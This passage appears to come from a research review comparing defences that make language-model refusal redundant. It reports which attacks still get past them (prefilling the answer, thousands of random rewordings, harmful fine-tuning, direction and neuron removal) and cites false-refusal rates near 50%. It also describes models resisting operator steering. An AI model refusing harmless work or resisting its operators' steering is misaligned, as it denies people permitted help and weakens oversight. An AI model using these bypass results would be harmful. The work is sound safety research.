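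Prompt attacks also became less effective, although the training data contained no examples of them. Across ten ways of rewording harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 4 percentage points, and those on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points.

Varying the training data may be a simpler way to spread refusal out. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make removing the refusal direction less effective.

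### Comparison with Circuit Breaker and Deep Refusal

Circuit Breaker trains a model to divert its internal states away from a harmful answer as soon as they start to lead to one. Like Deep Refusal, it was not designed to create backup pathways. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared both with their own method on Llama-3-8B:

| Defence | Neuron removal, first attack | Neuron removal, second attack | Direction removal | Reworded requests | Harmless prompts refused |
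|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 48% | 5% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 16% | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 22% | 48% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 18% | 1% |

Circuit Breaker was slightly better than Addition by Subtraction against reworded requests. It withstood the first neuron attack well but was hardly better than no defence against the second. A developer who had tried only the first way of removing neurons could easily have judged it robust. Deep Refusal withstood all the attacks fairly well but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

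Coalson and Hong also found that Deep Refusal causes many false refusals. On Granite-4.1-8B, a more recent model, it had a lower attack success rate than fail-closed alignment (0.7% against 1.9%), but it answered only 65% of harmless prompts, while fail-closed alignment answered almost 100%. Attack success rates are therefore of limited use without false refusal rates. The comparisons include Circuit Breaker on only one model. Neither group tested the other's method, so there is no direct evidence on whether redundancy among directions or among neurons protects better.

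### How the defences fare when attackers adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence will look for weaknesses in the defended model instead of reusing an attack that worked on the original. Three of the six prompt attacks in Coalson and Hong's main test do this automatically by adjusting the prompt to the model under attack. None of the three succeeded more than 4% of the time against any of the five models with fail-closed alignment.

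They also recalculated the refusal direction in the trained models and removed it, removing only one new direction in each test. Two methods of calculating it gave attack success rates of at most 1.5% in three of the four models tested, but one method reached 17% in Llama-3-8B. To get harmful answers most of the time by removing safety neurons, an attacker in most cases had to sacrifice about 19% of the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, compared with less than 8% in three of the four original models.

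Some weaknesses remained:

- One prompt attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma-2-9B.
- An attacker who could try thousands of random variations of each request succeeded on 12% to 14% of requests in the two models tested, down from 82% to 98%.
- When the attacker could write the first few words of the model's answer, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The average over all five models fell from 50% to 22%.

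The Llama-3-8B result is striking because ordinary prompt attacks succeeded against that model only 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. Redundancy helps only when a failure leaves some pathways working, so several pathways that help a model begin a refusal may be of little use once its answer has begun with agreement.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested a simpler adaptation by letting the attacker remove three times as many neurons from their trained models, or 15% of the total. Harm scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below the 0.71 to 0.81 of the undefended models, which had lost a third as many neurons. The score counts the most harmful answer to each prompt across all rounds of removal, so extra rounds can only increase it. But removing more neurons is a fairly weak adaptation, and an attacker who chose neurons in a new way might do better.

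Fine-tuning is a more serious gap. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from their threat model, and Coalson and Hong don't test it. Yet fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most refusal in the ordinary models that Asif and Amiri tested. In theory, a person who removes components has to deal with each backup separately, whereas gradient-based training can weaken every pathway that contributes to refusal at the same time. Redundancy might slow this training down, but at present it is a defence against component removal and clever prompts, not retraining.

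### Whether redundancy makes a model harder to steer

A model's backup refusal pathways are part of the system the operator is trying to steer, so they can keep the model refusing when the operator wants it to refuse less. By contrast, a backup actuator in an engineered system only gives the operator an extra option.

Suppose a model refuses whenever any one of three features exceeds 1. If a prompt produces values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the model answers, and the operator can make it refuse by raising a single feature above 1. If a harmless question produces values of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3, the model wrongly refuses, and the operator has to lower all three features to 1 or below to get an answer. This kind of redundancy should make it easy to steer the model towards refusal and hard to steer it away.

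Fail-closed alignment appears to have this asymmetry. In Llama-3-8B, adding any one of three directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless prompts, while removing all ten rarely stopped it from refusing harmful prompts. There is little direct evidence on the conflict, because Coalson and Hong did not test whether steering could correct false refusals, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test steering as an operator's tool.

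In the closest study, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse. They used example answers, example answers with written reasoning, or ORPO, a form of preference training. In Gemma-2-9B, both ORPO and plain example answers spread refusal evenly across the attention heads and feed-forward blocks they examined.

Steering a single head worked poorly in these two versions of Gemma. In the version trained on plain example answers, it hardly reduced harmful answers. In the ORPO version, it left more false refusals than steering whole layers did. Whole-layer steering reduced the ORPO version's refusals of harmless prompts from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a small increase in harmful answers. This suggests that an operator can still steer a model whose refusal behaviour is widely spread, but needs to intervene on more than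 a single head.

The evidence is weak for three reasons. Single-head steering also failed in Llama-3.1-8B, even though one head had a dominant effect there, because the text broke down into repetition. Evenly spread refusal may not be redundant, since every part might still be necessary. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO model twice without steering, 7% of a set of harmless prompts changed from refusal to an answer, so some of the improvement from 31.2% to 20.4% could be chance.

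They describe their findings as a trilemma because no training method they tried combined widely spread refusal, steering that leaves general ability intact, and safety behaviour that small local edits can correct. But they trained only nine models, none with a method designed to create backups, so other methods may be able to achieve all three.

Losing the ability to steer away from refusal may also matter less than it seems, because such steering is risky in ordinary models. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steering made models answer more harmless questions that look harmful, and they mostly kept their general ability and still refused plain harmful requests. But it also made jailbreaks more effective. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, robustness to jailbreaks fell by 35% to 55%, and the steering method that helped most with harmless questions reduced robustness the most.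 A developer with a redundantly trained model could instead reduce false refusals during training, for example by increasing λ in fail-closed alignment.

Models can also resist steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered five models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered everyday questions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again while the steering was still on. It restarted and gave a better answer in 3.8% of trials, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. It never restarted this way without steering.

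Part of this recovery is a reaction to text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. But once the steered model had corrected itself, it stayed on topic better than it did after an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length, so the recent text explains only about half of the improvement. They point out that such resistance could hinder an operator's safety steering as much as an attacker's steering. But they tested only steering toward irrelevant topics and counted only corrections the model stated explicitly, so the results don't show how often a model would resist steering that affects safety.

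Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track after going off topic raised its success rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training a model to recognise steering is a less promising way to make it resist. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), models with 7 to 70 billion parameters learned to detect up to 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts they had not seen in training. But they also became easier to steer on a test of factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points, and complied with more harmful requests even without steering.
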